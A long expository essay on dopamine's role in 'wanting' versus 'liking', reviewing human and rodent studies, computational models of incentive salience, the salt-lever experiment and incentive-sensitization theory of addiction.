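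The detailed scores do not support that reading. The claim rests on the total score of a clinical rating scale, which rose by 4.6 points under the drug. When Osugo and colleagues looked at the scale's components separately, the drug had increased only blunted emotional expression and sparse speech. Neither anhedonia (p = 0.35) nor motivation (p = 0.18) changed significantly. The total score also rose most in volunteers who developed the stiffness and slowness typical of Parkinson's disease (correlation 0.62), and someone with a stiff face will look less expressive to an interviewer whatever he feels. With about 25 people, the comparison could have missed a moderate loss of pleasure, or the loss of motivation that Berridge and Robinson would predict. The drug did weaken the response to winning money in the caudate, part of the upper striatum, but that brain activity could reflect pleasure,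 wanting or learning.

### Choosing a drug that feels like nothing

Marian Fischman's research on cocaine users provides a striking human case of wanting without liking. The users pressed one button more than another to get injections into a vein, while calling both buttons worthless and believing that both delivered only salt water that day.

Hoping for cocaine could explain why they pressed at all, but they would not have pressed one button more than the other unless the drug had some effect on them. Hope seems even less important in a similar experiment with morphine. Opioid users worked for a very low dose that they said had no effect and must be a placebo, but they did not work for an actual placebo. Users who were only hoping for the drug would presumably have worked for both. The researchers concluded that morphine can reinforce behaviour without any feeling that the user can report,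 and so without euphoria.

Robinson and Berridge interpret both experiments as cases of wanting without conscious desire for the thing chosen, though the volunteers probably did desire the drug in general. Neither experiment manipulated dopamine. Cocaine raises dopamine, so it is a plausible cause of the preference, but a direct test would require giving the users a dopamine blocker and seeing whether the preference disappears.

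### Evidence that dopamine affects pleasure

The most direct challenge to this account comes from a study of music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) had 27 healthy people listen to music in three sessions. The participants took levodopa, from which the brain makes dopamine, before one session; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, before another; and a lactose placebo before the third. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken. The researchers measured pleasure by participants' ratings, the chills they reported, and their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. They measured motivation by letting participants bid their own money for the songs. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both pleasure and motivation, and risperidone reduced both.

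Antoni Rodríguez-Fornells, who led the group, says in the University of Barcelona's *Dopamine modulates reward experiences elicited by music* that enjoying a piece, wanting to hear it again and being willing to pay for it "all depends on the released dopamine". He is more cautious in his summary for ICREA, the Catalan research institution, suggesting that dopamine may do something different or additional in abstract activities such as listening to music. He also accepts there that in animals the pleasure of food depends mainly on opioids.

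Two drugs with opposite effects on dopamine moved pleasure in opposite directions, so the result is hard to attribute to drowsiness, which risperidone can cause, or to risperidone's action on serotonin receptors. This is good evidence that changing dopamine changes how much people enjoy music, but it is less clear whether dopamine produces the enjoyment. Skin conductance and chills track arousal, and *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* notes that very unpleasant stimuli raise arousal as well as very pleasant ones. More importantly, much of the enjoyment of a song lies in anticipating what comes next. If dopamine makes the next phrase more compelling, it may well make the song more enjoyable without producing the pleasure itself. Food already in the mouth involves less anticipation, which might be why the same kind of drug doesn't change how good a milkshake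 tastes. Nobody has yet tested this explanation against the simpler one that dopamine contributes to some pleasures and not others. Recent evidence also suggests that opioid receptors take part in musical pleasure, so dopamine and opioids may both matter.

A different challenge comes from *Hedonic eating is controlled by dopamine neurons that oppose GLP-1R satiety* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), in which mice licked a spout for Ensure, a sweet liquid food, at full strength or diluted to a fifth. Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area stayed active for as long as the mice kept licking, and were more active for the stronger drink. The researchers then used light to make these neurons more active whenever a mouse licked the diluted drink, aiming for the level that the full-strength drink normally produces. The mice went on licking for longer each time, as if the drink tasted better.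 Suppressing the neurons made each bout of licking shorter. Neither treatment changed how often the mice started to drink, and the same light had no effect when it was not tied to licking.

Zhu and colleagues treat the length of a licking bout as a measure of how good food tastes. But licking bouts also depend on wanting, as the rats on dopamine blockers showed, so a mouse that licks for longer may like the drink more or may only be more strongly drawn to continue. Zhu and colleagues say that the effects on subjective experience still need study, and a taste reactivity test in the same mice would be an obvious next step. The experiment shows that dopamine helps to keep an animal eating once it has started, but not whether it makes the food more pleasant.

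Zhu's results in mice weaken one of the older arguments against the anhedonia hypothesis. Berridge and Robinson had pointed out that in highly trained monkeys, dopamine neurons fire at the cue and often stay silent when the juice arrives, which would be odd if those neurons produced the pleasure of juice. But the monkeys received a small, fixed amount that the cue had fully predicted, whereas Zhu's mice could keep drinking, and their dopamine neurons stayed active throughout. The timing of dopamine activity therefore can't rule out a role in pleasure, and the case against the hypothesis has to rest on experiments that change dopamine and measure liking.

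Dopamine may also affect liking through learning. In 1998 Berridge and Robinson taught their dopamine-depleted rats only that a taste was bad. They thought the rats could probably also learn to like a taste more, but left the question open. A study published in *Nature* in November 2026 bears on that question. According to *Wie das Gehirn lernt, Kaffee, Schokolade und Milchshakes zu mögen* (2026), a report from the German science news service idw, nutrients in a mouse's gut cause a slow, lasting release of dopamine in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning and evaluation. Mice in which the researchers had interrupted this circuit ate normally but could not learn that a flavour came with calories. When the researchers activated the circuit artificially, mice learned the link without receiving any nutrients. Brain scans of people who had drunk a milkshake or a glucose solution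 pointed to the left basolateral amygdala.

Zachary Knight, one of the senior scientists, says that once the brain has linked the flavour of a coffee to the lift from caffeine, the coffee starts to taste much better. If he is right, dopamine helps determine what an animal will later enjoy, even though it does not produce the enjoyment at the time. This would not contradict the 1998 results, because Berridge and Robinson measured dopamine in the striatum and not in the amygdala, and disgust after nausea may depend on different mechanisms from a taste acquired through nourishment. But learning that a flavour predicts calories could make a mouse seek that flavour without enjoying it more, so the mouse result alone does not show that the coffee tastes better. The case for that claim would be stronger if the mice's facial expressions also changed.

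### Dopamine and effort

The psychologist John Salamone agrees with Berridge and Robinson that dopamine does not produce liking, but disagrees with them about what it does. In his best-known experiment, a hungry rat can press a lever for a food it prefers or eat ordinary chow available freely in the cage. A healthy rat mostly presses the lever. When Salamone interfered with dopamine, rats pressed less and ate more of the chow. They still had an appetite, and when both foods were free they preferred the same one as before. On his account, dopamine helps animals overcome obstacles to getting what they want, such as the work of pressing a lever or climbing a barrier.

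Salamone's findings are a difficulty for a simple version of incentive salience. If dopamine adds to the pull of rewards, and tastier food has more pull, then changing dopamine should change which food an animal picks even when both are free. *Putting desire on a budget* sets out this argument. Salamone found no such change when the food took little or no work to get, but found that dopamine altered choices once the animal had to work for the food it preferred. A defender of incentive salience could answer that a rat in front of two free foods needs only a small difference in pull to choose the better one, so a weaker pull overall would not show. That answer is reasonable, but it makes incentive salience hard to tell apart from Salamone's view with tests of this kind.

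Near-total loss of dopamine is harder to explain on Salamone's view. The rats in the 1998 experiment would not eat soft cereal placed in front of them, which takes very little effort. He could reply that even a step and a bite take a lot of effort for an animal with almost no dopamine, and his own rats, which had lost less dopamine, did keep eating. But if any movement counts as effort, his account becomes close to Berridge and Robinson's, which is that food no longer attracts the animal enough to make it move.

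Studies of Parkinson's patients allow a better comparison, because researchers can vary reward and effort independently. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025) tested whether patients would accept offers of a reward in return for physical effort, both on and off their dopamine medication. For patients without depression, the odds of accepting were 1.66 times as high on the medication. The medication also made their choices more sensitive to the size of the reward. If dopamine only made effort feel easier, it should mainly have changed how patients responded to harder tasks, so this is some support for the idea that it makes people want the reward more. The result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and in patients who also had depression the medication made acceptance less likely.

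Another study of the same year, *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, had patients squeeze a hand grip to earn rewards for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. The medication made them more willing to work for the stranger. This suggests that dopamine can motivate people to work for rewards they won't consume themselves, although they may get satisfaction from helping. The study does not show whether dopamine causes liking, because the patients made choices and did not rate their pleasure.

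### How often wanting and liking separate

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls accepts that blocking dopamine in people reduces wanting but not liking. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), however, he argues that wanting and liking diverge mostly when someone interferes with the brain artificially. In his theory, the same genes and brain systems define both the rewards an animal works for and the ones that please it when they arrive, so an animal would normally want what it likes. He treats motivation as the state of pursuing an expected reward, and emotion as the state that follows when the reward comes or fails to come.

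Most of the evidence fits Rolls's description. It comes from toxins, mutations, drugs and injections into the brain, and it shows that wanting and liking have separate mechanisms. The cocaine and morphine users are only a partial exception, because they chose freely but the reward was a drug that acts directly on the brain. Hunger, which changes motivation naturally, raises both wanting and liking. A hungry rat works harder for sugar and also shows more liking for it. Rolls is probably right that the two usually rise and fall together in an animal whose brain has not been manipulated. But they can also separate without any intervention, as when a bakery smell makes someone who has just eaten want a bun they would not much enjoy.

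## How a cue's pull depends on learning and present need

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the burst of dopamine at a cue teaches the animal, makes it want the reward at that moment, or does both. The answer affects how quickly a cue can gain or lose its pull. If the pull depends only on learned value, it can change only through new experience with the cue or the reward. If the animal's present state, such as hunger, also contributes, the pull could change overnight.

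### Teaching or motivating

The two roles are hard to separate because ordinary cues involve both. In *What does dopamine mean?*, Joshua Berke points out that an unexpected cue for reward usually invigorates an animal and gives it something to learn at once. A researcher who records dopamine only when the cue appears therefore can't tell which role the burst serves.

Experiments that change dopamine directly are more informative. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) reviews studies in which researchers used light or an electrode to excite dopamine neurons whenever a monkey or rodent did a particular thing, and the animals then did it more. When researchers suppressed the neurons instead, rodents learned to avoid whatever brought the suppression on. These results fit the idea that dopamine is a teaching signal, but they also fit a simpler idea, that extra dopamine makes the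 reward seem better and the animal then learns about it in the usual way. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, describe a newer experiment that compared the two explanations and found that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, not simply by raising the perceived value of the reward.

There is also good evidence that dopamine has immediate effects. According to the abstract of *Rethinking Reward*, a University of Oxford talk, boosting dopamine immediately makes animals more willing to work, and dopamine release ramps up as they approach a reward. A prediction error should stay near zero during a familiar approach, so the ramp looks more like a running estimate of value. Wyvell and Berridge's amphetamine experiment also supports an immediate effect, because the rats had no new reward to learn from during the test. According to *Motivation, attention,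 and uncertainty* (2026), blocking dopamine stops rats from learning to approach a cue for food (sign-tracking) but not from learning to approach the dish where the food arrives.

### One signal with two uses

McClure, Daw and Montague (2003), in *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, proposed that a single dopamine signal does both jobs. The signal is the temporal-difference prediction error, δ. The brain uses it to update learned value, and also to decide whether to take the action that the animal is considering. In their model the animal considers one action at a time, estimates the prediction error that the action would bring, and accepts the action with probability

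P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

Here m sets how strongly the error influences the choice, and b is how much a dopamine-blocking drug reduces the signal. Suppose m is 2 and a step forward would bring an error of 0.5. Without the drug, b is 0 and the animal accepts the step with probability 0.73. With b at 1, the value McClure and colleagues used in their simulation, the probability falls to 0.27. An animal that rejects a step considers another action a moment later, so the drug makes it slower without changing where it wants to go.

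The model reproduces an experiment in which Ikemoto and Panksepp trained rats to run down a one-armed maze for sugar water. They then inhibited the dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area in some rats and blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens in others. Both groups ran much more slowly, but drank a normal amount in the 30 seconds allowed when the researchers moved them to the bottle.

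Learned value changes by the same reduced signal:

new value = old value + α(δ − b)

where α is the learning rate. This explains why a weak dose of a dopamine blocker takes time to work. Wise and colleagues gave rats low doses of pimozide and found that they ran normally at first, then slowed progressively over a second day of testing a week later, much like rats that found no food at the end of the maze. In the model, a trained rat expects the food, so δ is zero when it arrives. If b is 0.2, the cells that receive dopamine get a signal of −0.2, as if the meal had been smaller than expected. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the goal drops by 0.1 on that visit, and the places leading up to it lose value afterwards. Wise's lever-pressing rats, which also started normally and then gave up, fit the same explanation. It does not require the food to become less pleasant.

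I think this is the most useful part of the 2003 paper, because it shows that the teaching and motivating accounts predict many of the same results. But McClure and colleagues also equated incentive salience with expected future reward, which in their model is the learned value. On that definition, a cue's pull can't change until the animal learns from new experience.

### Recent experiments on the two roles

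In rats, the effect of dopamine stimulation depends on how fast the neurons fire. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) used a standard learning effect called blocking. A rat that already knows a light means food learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. If researchers stimulate dopamine neurons when the food arrives, the rat does learn about the tone, as if the food were a surprise.

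Stimulation at 20 pulses a second worked as a teaching signal. At 50 pulses a second, the rats pressed a lever just to get the stimulation. Dopamine also tended to restore learning most in the rats that pressed most for the fast stimulation (correlation 0.60, p = 0.045). The researchers concluded that the difference came from the firing rate, not from different sets of neurons.

So the same cells can drive learning without producing something that animals will work hard for. But pressing for the stimulation shows that rats treat it as a reward, not that dopamine makes them want some other reward more. The correlation comes from a small group and only just reached significance.

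*Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors* (2024) describes an experiment without cues. The researchers stimulated mice's dopamine neurons for half a second when the mice entered one of three unmarked places in a round arena. A mouse could not get two stimulations in a row at the same place, so it had to move between them. Over several sessions the mice took shorter routes and ran faster. The researchers conclude that dopamine first builds a preference for the places and can later bring that preference out in behaviour. Because there was no cue to trigger dopamine and movement together, they could control when dopamine arrived.

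In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, Korbisch and Ahmed (2026) found that the same prediction error had immediate and delayed effects in people. Volunteers reached for targets that gave a reward with a probability of 0, 33, 66 or 100%, and they moved faster towards targets that were more likely to give one. When they learned the outcome, their hand briefly sped up or slowed down in proportion to the prediction error, and their movements on later trials reflected the updated expectation. This is what we would expect if one signal both affected current movement and updated expectations. But the experiment measured movement rather than dopamine, so it supports a role for dopamine only indirectly.

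Much of the current debate is about dopamine's role in teaching. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original prediction-error account "probably too simple". Critics argue in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* that some recent findings are fundamentally inconsistent with it. Defenders reply in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that no model explains every observation. They compare temporal-difference learning to the ideal gas law, which is very useful even though real gases do not strictly obey it. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) reports that dopamine does follow prediction errors once researchers account for what the animal thinks is happening in the task. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of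 dopamine prediction errors*, describe the hypothesis as controversial but still one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, which had no value to the animals. Dopamine may therefore help animals learn which events follow others, as well as how good things are.

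The evidence favours the view that dopamine both teaches and changes motivation at the time, though researchers still disagree about exactly what it teaches. But these experiments do not test whether a cue's pull is the same thing as its learned value. A test would have to change how much the animal values the reward, then measure the cue's pull before the animal can learn about the change.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

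Mike Robinson (not the Terry Robinson of the earlier experiments) and Berridge ran such a test in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They used a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. Rats dislike it and normally won't drink it, so the researchers delivered it through a tube into the cheek, as in the taste reactivity test.

Twelve female rats learned about three metal levers. One slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, followed by a squirt of the salt solution. Another came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, followed by a squirt of sugar water. The third lever predicted nothing. Pressing a lever made no difference to what the rats got.

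After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats one evening with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The rats had never been short of sodium, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. The next day the researchers presented the levers again without delivering any solution.

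The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. All of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it after its first appearance. One rat went to the lever's slot in the wall before the lever came out.

The change was specific to salt. The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and almost never approached the lever that predicted nothing, so they had not become more active or more interested in levers in general. Mike Robinson and Berridge accept that earlier training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats find a metal lever attractive, but this can't explain why the salt lever became attractive only when the rats needed salt.

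Later the same day the researchers presented the lever followed by the salt solution. The rats now made 40 times as many liking reactions to the salt as on any previous day, and fewer than half as many disgust reactions. Tasting it did not make them approach the lever more than before. That night they had access to a milder salt solution in their home cages and drank an average of 20.67 millilitres, compared with 2.67 millilitres in their normal state. Five days after the test, when their sodium had returned to normal, the lever had lost most of its attraction and the rats partly avoided it again, although they had not tasted the concentrated salt in the meantime.

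Earlier experiments had found similar effects in sodium-deprived rats, which pressed more on a lever previously paired with salt, drank more of an almond or banana solution previously mixed with salt, and returned to places where they had once received salt. But those rats might have been using the cue to relieve an unpleasant state. In the 2013 experiment, the lever was not salty and pressing it had never brought salt. The rats still sniffed and gnawed it, which suggests that the cue itself had become attractive.

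### Wanting without remembered liking

The rats had no memory of enjoying this salt, but they liked it when they next tasted it, so wanting and liking had both changed with the need. The result is sometimes described as wanting something that was never liked, which is accurate only about the past. Unlike the dopamine experiments, this one does not show wanting rising while liking stays the same.

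In more than 80% of the rats, the lever itself produced signs of liking (tongue protrusions and paw licks) towards the end of its presentations, although no salt had arrived. The rats may therefore have approached the lever because it already gave them some pleasure, or because they now expected to enjoy the salt. Mike Robinson and Berridge can't exclude either explanation from the behaviour alone. Pleasure is less likely to have driven the approach, because the approach began as soon as the lever appeared, before these reactions. Either way, the rats' change in behaviour could not have come from remembered pleasure, because they had never enjoyed the salt before.

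The researchers measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells, in 21 other rats to see which parts of the brain were involved. Three groups were short of sodium. One of these met the salt lever, one tasted salt, and one met no lever. The remaining rats were in a normal state. The table compares the rats that met the lever while short of sodium with those in a normal state.

| Brain region | Increase in Fos | p-value |
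|---|---|---|
| Accumbens shell, front half | 1,700% | 0.004 |
| Accumbens shell, back half | About triple | 0.039 |
| Ventral pallidum, front half | More than 600% | 0.006 |
| Infralimbic cortex | More than 550% | 0.021 |
| Ventral tegmental area | More than 450% | 0.033 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | More than 333% | 0.111 |

Sodium need without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions, with no significant increase in the ventral tegmental area. These results fit the idea that the lever and the need together activate the brain's reward circuits. They are less conclusive than the percentages make them seem, because the groups were very small and Fos does not show whether the active cells released dopamine. The paper also describes no group that encountered the salt lever without needing sodium, so it does not show the effect of the lever alone.

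*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes recordings from the ventral pallidum of rats that had learned that one tone meant intense salt and another meant sugar. Normally, only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. When the rats were short of sodium, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, even before the rats had tasted salt again. A tone gives a rat nothing to approach or chew, so the extra firing was probably not caused by the rats' movements.

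### A state factor called kappa

Zhang and colleagues set out to describe how present need changes a cue's pull. They start from the temporal-difference rule, in which the value of a cue is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what comes next. They leave the stored values alone and alter the reward at the moment the animal meets the cue:

pull of the cue = adjusted reward + γ × value of the next situation

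The adjustment depends on κ (kappa), a positive number that reflects the animal's present state. When that state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and the cue's pull equals its learned value. Appetite raises κ above 1, and having had enough lowers it towards 0. Each need has its own κ, which adjusts the pull of cues for that kind of reward.

In most cases the adjusted reward is κ × r, where r is the learned reward. If sugar has a learned reward of 2 and hunger sets κ at 1.5, the adjusted reward is 3. If the rat has just eaten its fill and κ is 0.1, the adjusted reward is 0.2.

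Multiplication can't explain the salt lever. Suppose the learned reward of the salt is −2. Multiplying a negative number by any positive number leaves it negative, and a κ of 20 would give −40, so a rat in great need of salt should flee the lever more desperately than before. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second form for such cases:

adjusted reward = r + log κ

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the salt's adjusted reward is −2 + 3 = +1, and the lever attracts the rat. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, so the learned reward again does not change.

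A negative κ would also give the salt a positive value, but it would reverse the order of the animal's preferences. The table shows this for three solutions, each saltier and nastier than the one before.

| Solution | Learned reward | Multiplied by 20 | Multiplied by −1 | After adding log 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salty | −1 | −20 | +1 | +2 |
| Very salty | −2 | −40 | +2 | +1 |
| Extremely salty | −3 | −60 | +3 | 0 |

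A multiplier of −1 would make the solution that the rat hated most its favourite. But rats short of sodium still prefer moderately salty water to extremely salty water, and adding instead of multiplying preserves that order.

Suppose a first cue leads to a second cue, which leads to sugar worth 1. The first cue brings no immediate reward for κ to multiply, so its pull is just the discounted value of the second cue, say 0.9. The second cue leads straight to the sugar, so a κ of 3 raises its pull to 3. The model therefore predicts that a drug that raises κ should strengthen the second cue much more than the first, even though the first cue gives more new information. Zhang and colleagues report that amphetamine shifted firing in the ventral pallidum in this direction. If dopamine affected only learning, firing should not change until the rats had experienced the sugar again under the drug.

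The model's weakness is that it has two formulas and no independent rule for choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues use addition when a cue's value changes sign and multiplication when it does not, so they must know the result before they can choose. Their recordings from the pallidum did not settle which formula was needed, because a neuron can't fire less than zero times a second. The data could reflect a rise from no wanting to strong wanting, which multiplication can describe. The 2013 experiment gives stronger evidence for a change of sign, because the rats actively avoided the lever before they approached it.

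Addition causes another problem, because the lever that predicted nothing has a learned reward of 0, and adding 3 would make it more attractive than the salt lever. The model avoids this by applying the salt κ only to cues for salt. But the brain cannot tell from a learned reward of 0 or −2 whether a lever predicted salt, so it must have stored something about the lever besides its value.

### Salt as more than one thing

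Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, argue that multiplication is enough if the animal values several features of the salt separately. Concentrated salt supplies sodium, which is good for a rat that lacks it, but it also threatens to leave the body with too much salt or too little water. Each feature has its own state factor, and the pull is the sum:

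pull = κ(sodium) × sodium value + κ(excess) × excess value

In their example, a moderate solution has a sodium value of 0.5 and an excess value of 0, while a strong solution has a sodium value of 1 and an excess value of −1. The factor for avoiding excess stays at 2, so the strong solution always carries a penalty of 2. The factor for sodium changes with need.

| Rat's state | κ for sodium | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
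|---|---|---|---|
| Too much salt | −1 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Some need | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Great need | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The strong solution changes from repulsive to attractive, and the rat prefers the moderate one throughout. Smith and Read also give a version in which one brain system handles approach and another avoidance, and cite extensive anatomical evidence for it.

Their model also has a limit, which they acknowledge. With these numbers, the strong solution becomes attractive when the sodium factor passes 2 and more attractive than the moderate one when it passes 4, but rats have not shown that reversal in preference. Smith and Read reply that a living animal probably couldn't survive such extreme need. That is plausible, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so nobody knows how far apart the two thresholds are in a real rat. I still find their account more convincing than the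 two formulas because it explains the change of sign by treating strong salt as always partly good, with the good part counting only once the rat needs sodium.

*Reward Bases* (2024) applies a similar idea to learning. Its learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward and trains each with its own prediction error. When it meets a cue, it weights these values by its present needs and adds them up. If the weight on salt changes, the pull of every salt cue changes at once, with no new learning and no effect on the pull of sugar cues. The model reproduces the responses of dopamine neurons in rats that had eaten their fill of one of two foods, which standard temporal-difference learning cannot do. To account for the 2013 experiment, the learner would have to record how much salt the lever brought as well as how nasty it was. It would also need a separate store for each need before that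 need first arose. This is reasonable for sodium, since every rat's ancestors faced shortages of it.

### Looking up the salt and valuing it afresh

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have used a form of model-based valuation, although psychologists had usually assumed that simple cues work in a model-free way. The stored value of the salt lever was negative, and a change in the rat's body would not have altered it. The rat's brain must therefore have recorded that the lever leads to salt, separately from whether salt was good or bad. When the lever appeared, the rat could retrieve "salt" and value it according to its present state.

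For a cue that leads straight to an outcome, the calculation is

value of cue now = probability of the outcome × worth of the outcome in the present state

If the lever always brings salt, and salt is now worth +1, the lever is worth +1. The sugar lever keeps its value because sugar is worth the same as before. If a cue led to a longer sequence of outcomes, the animal would add up the discounted worth of each one.

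Dayan and Berridge think that Zhang's model tacitly relies on this kind of knowledge. To apply the right κ, the brain has to know which reward is coming, separate the immediate reward from the value of everything after it, and know which situation comes next, which together amount to a model of the world. They therefore think κ describes well how the pull changes but leaves out the process behind the change. Berridge helped write the 2009 model, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

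Their reading also has a gap, which they discuss. A planner normally uses memory to judge how good an outcome is, and the rat remembered this salt only as disgusting. Knowing that the lever predicts salt does not explain how the rat knew the salt was now good.

Dayan and Berridge consider an old idea of Pavlov's, that a cue comes to activate some of the same brain areas as the thing it predicts. The lever might partly reactivate the taste of salt, and the rat's innate reward function, which responds to sodium need, might then score that taste much as it would score real salt. Animals do not have to learn that salt is good when sodium is low, so the rat would not need to remember enjoying it.

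Two findings support this explanation. The lever produced liking reactions before any salt arrived, as expected if it reactivated the taste. Wirsig and Grill also found that rats whose neocortex had been removed could still use what they had learned about a salt cue when they became short of sodium. The process that revalues the cue can therefore be quite simple, and need not resemble a person thinking through the consequences of an action. The animal does not mistake the cue for the reward. A hungry rat that has learned that another rat's arrival means food approaches and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

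### What this means for dopamine

The salt experiment counts against the 2003 proposal's claim that a cue's pull is its stored expectation of reward, but it is compatible with the claim that one signal can drive both learning and motivation. Suppose the brain computes a new value of +1 for the lever when it appears, and the rat was expecting nothing just before. The prediction error is then +1, even though every past experience of the lever was bad. That error could draw the rat forward at once and also begin to correct the old stored value.

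This would require dopamine to follow freshly computed values, and there is now direct evidence that it can. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) trained rats on a cue for food, fed them until they were full, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The cue immediately released less dopamine, before the rats had experienced it with the now less valuable food. This happened whether they had filled up on that food or another. The researchers conclude that both model-based and model-free processes govern dopamine release. Costa and colleagues also found that accumbens dopamine reflected values that rats had inferred rather than directly experienced, with support from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex.

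Robke's experiment complements the salt result because it measured dopamine and used an ordinary change in appetite. But it tested only a fall in value, and the rats had been full before, so they could already have learned what food is worth after a meal. The experiment doesn't show that dopamine would rise for a reward the animal had only ever found disgusting. Nobody seems to have measured dopamine release at the salt lever, which would be the obvious experiment.

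### When a cue keeps its old pull

A cue's pull does not always change with need. In a 1952 experiment by Thistlethwaite, rats that had learned to find water in a maze while thirsty kept looking for water when they were hungry and ignored the place where there was food. They switched to the food only after they had eaten it while hungry. In other experiments, rats trained for a long time to work for a food kept responding to its cue after the researchers had made them averse to the food.

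Results for salt also conflict. Mike Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments where rats had to choose an action to get salt, rats newly short of sodium did not work harder for it until they had tasted it in that state. One explanation is that a cue's pull can reflect the new value at once, while deliberate choice depends on remembering how good an outcome was. Another, which Dayan and Berridge take from Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, is that the planning system estimates the new value, but the estimate is uncertain because the state is unfamiliar, so habit controls behavior until the animal has tasted the salt. Existing experiments do not show which explanation is right.

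A cue can keep its pull after its reward has lost value. The usual explanation is that long training turns the response into a habit, which relies on a stored value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may instead make the animal's prediction vaguer, which they call defocusing. A cue for watermelon, for example, may come to predict something like "juicy, pleasant food". If watermelon later makes the animal ill, it still values what the cue predicts, so the cue keeps attracting it until it tastes watermelon again.

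A stored value and a vague prediction would produce the same behaviour in most tests, but information from elsewhere should affect only the prediction. Dayan and Berridge give the example of someone drawn by the smell of street food they can't identify. If that person later reads in a newspaper that street food in London is unhygienic, the smell may become less tempting there, even though its stored value hasn't changed.

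## How wanting can grow while liking does not

A need for salt can make a lever attractive to a rat overnight, and the attraction fades once the need has passed. The attraction of an addictive drug can grow over years and persist after a person stops taking it. Many people complete a detoxification programme, are free of withdrawal symptoms, and relapse months or years later, sometimes without expecting much pleasure from the drug. Robinson and Berridge proposed incentive-sensitization theory in 1993 to explain such cases.

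### The theory as an argument

The theory combines three findings. Repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system over-reactive in vulnerable people, this sensitization lasts for months or years after they stop, and dopamine makes rewards wanted without making them liked. A vulnerable person who keeps using a drug will therefore want it more and more, whether or not the pleasure changes.

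If dopamine produced pleasure, a sensitized user would enjoy each dose more and could get by on less, which doesn't match how people describe addiction. Robinson and Berridge think this mismatch is probably why early theorists, including themselves, did not connect sensitization with addiction.

A sensitized system over-reacts in bursts rather than staying overactive all the time. The bursts come when the person meets a drug cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and stress or excitement can make them larger. The extra wanting can attach mainly to the drug and its cues because the bursts have so often accompanied them.

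The evidence for sensitization began with rats in the 1980s. After repeated doses of drugs such as amphetamine and cocaine, the same drug made the rats run about more and released more dopamine than it had at first. Genes, sex, hormones, earlier stress and the place where the rat received the drug all affected how strongly a rat sensitized. Later experiments showed that sensitized animals also pursue rewards harder, which addressed critics' objection that running about was irrelevant to addiction.

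A more serious objection came from experiments in which rats could give themselves cocaine for six or more hours a day. These rats seemed more addicted than rats with one to three hours of access, yet critics reported that they showed no sensitization. Later experiments found sensitization in such rats 30 days after the cocaine stopped. Tolerance, a temporary weakening of the drug's effect after heavy use, had hidden it. Rats that took cocaine in short binges with pauses, which is closer to how people use it, showed more addiction-like behaviour than either of the other groups.

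A rival theory is that people with addictions have too little dopamine activity. Brain scans often show that they have fewer D2 dopamine receptors, and the neuroscientist Nora Volkow and her colleagues have argued that this dulls their pleasure in drugs and everything else. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could cause the loss of receptors, that some studies show no loss, and that many of the studies that do show it also show unusually strong responses to drug cues in the same people.

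They also suggest that an ordinary laboratory may suppress a sensitized response because users don't expect drugs there. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes until a long flight is nearly over. Cocaine users who prepared the drug with their own equipment showed sensitized dopamine responses, but users in another study, who didn't have their equipment, did not. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can blame the setting when a scan finds no sensitization. Scanning the same users with and without their equipment would be a better test than comparing studies.

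The theory does not apply to everyone who uses drugs. About 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of patients given opioids for pain develop problems with them. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people use drugs for pleasure, company or relief and can stop when they choose.

### Ten years of drinking

The theory requires wanting to grow, but it does not require liking to fall. Many readers thought it required both, partly because a figure in the 1993 paper showed liking declining moderately while wanting rose. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame, but the paper's text said there was little objective evidence that users lose their euphoria. A user who enjoys a drug as much as ever but wants it more is therefore consistent with the theory.

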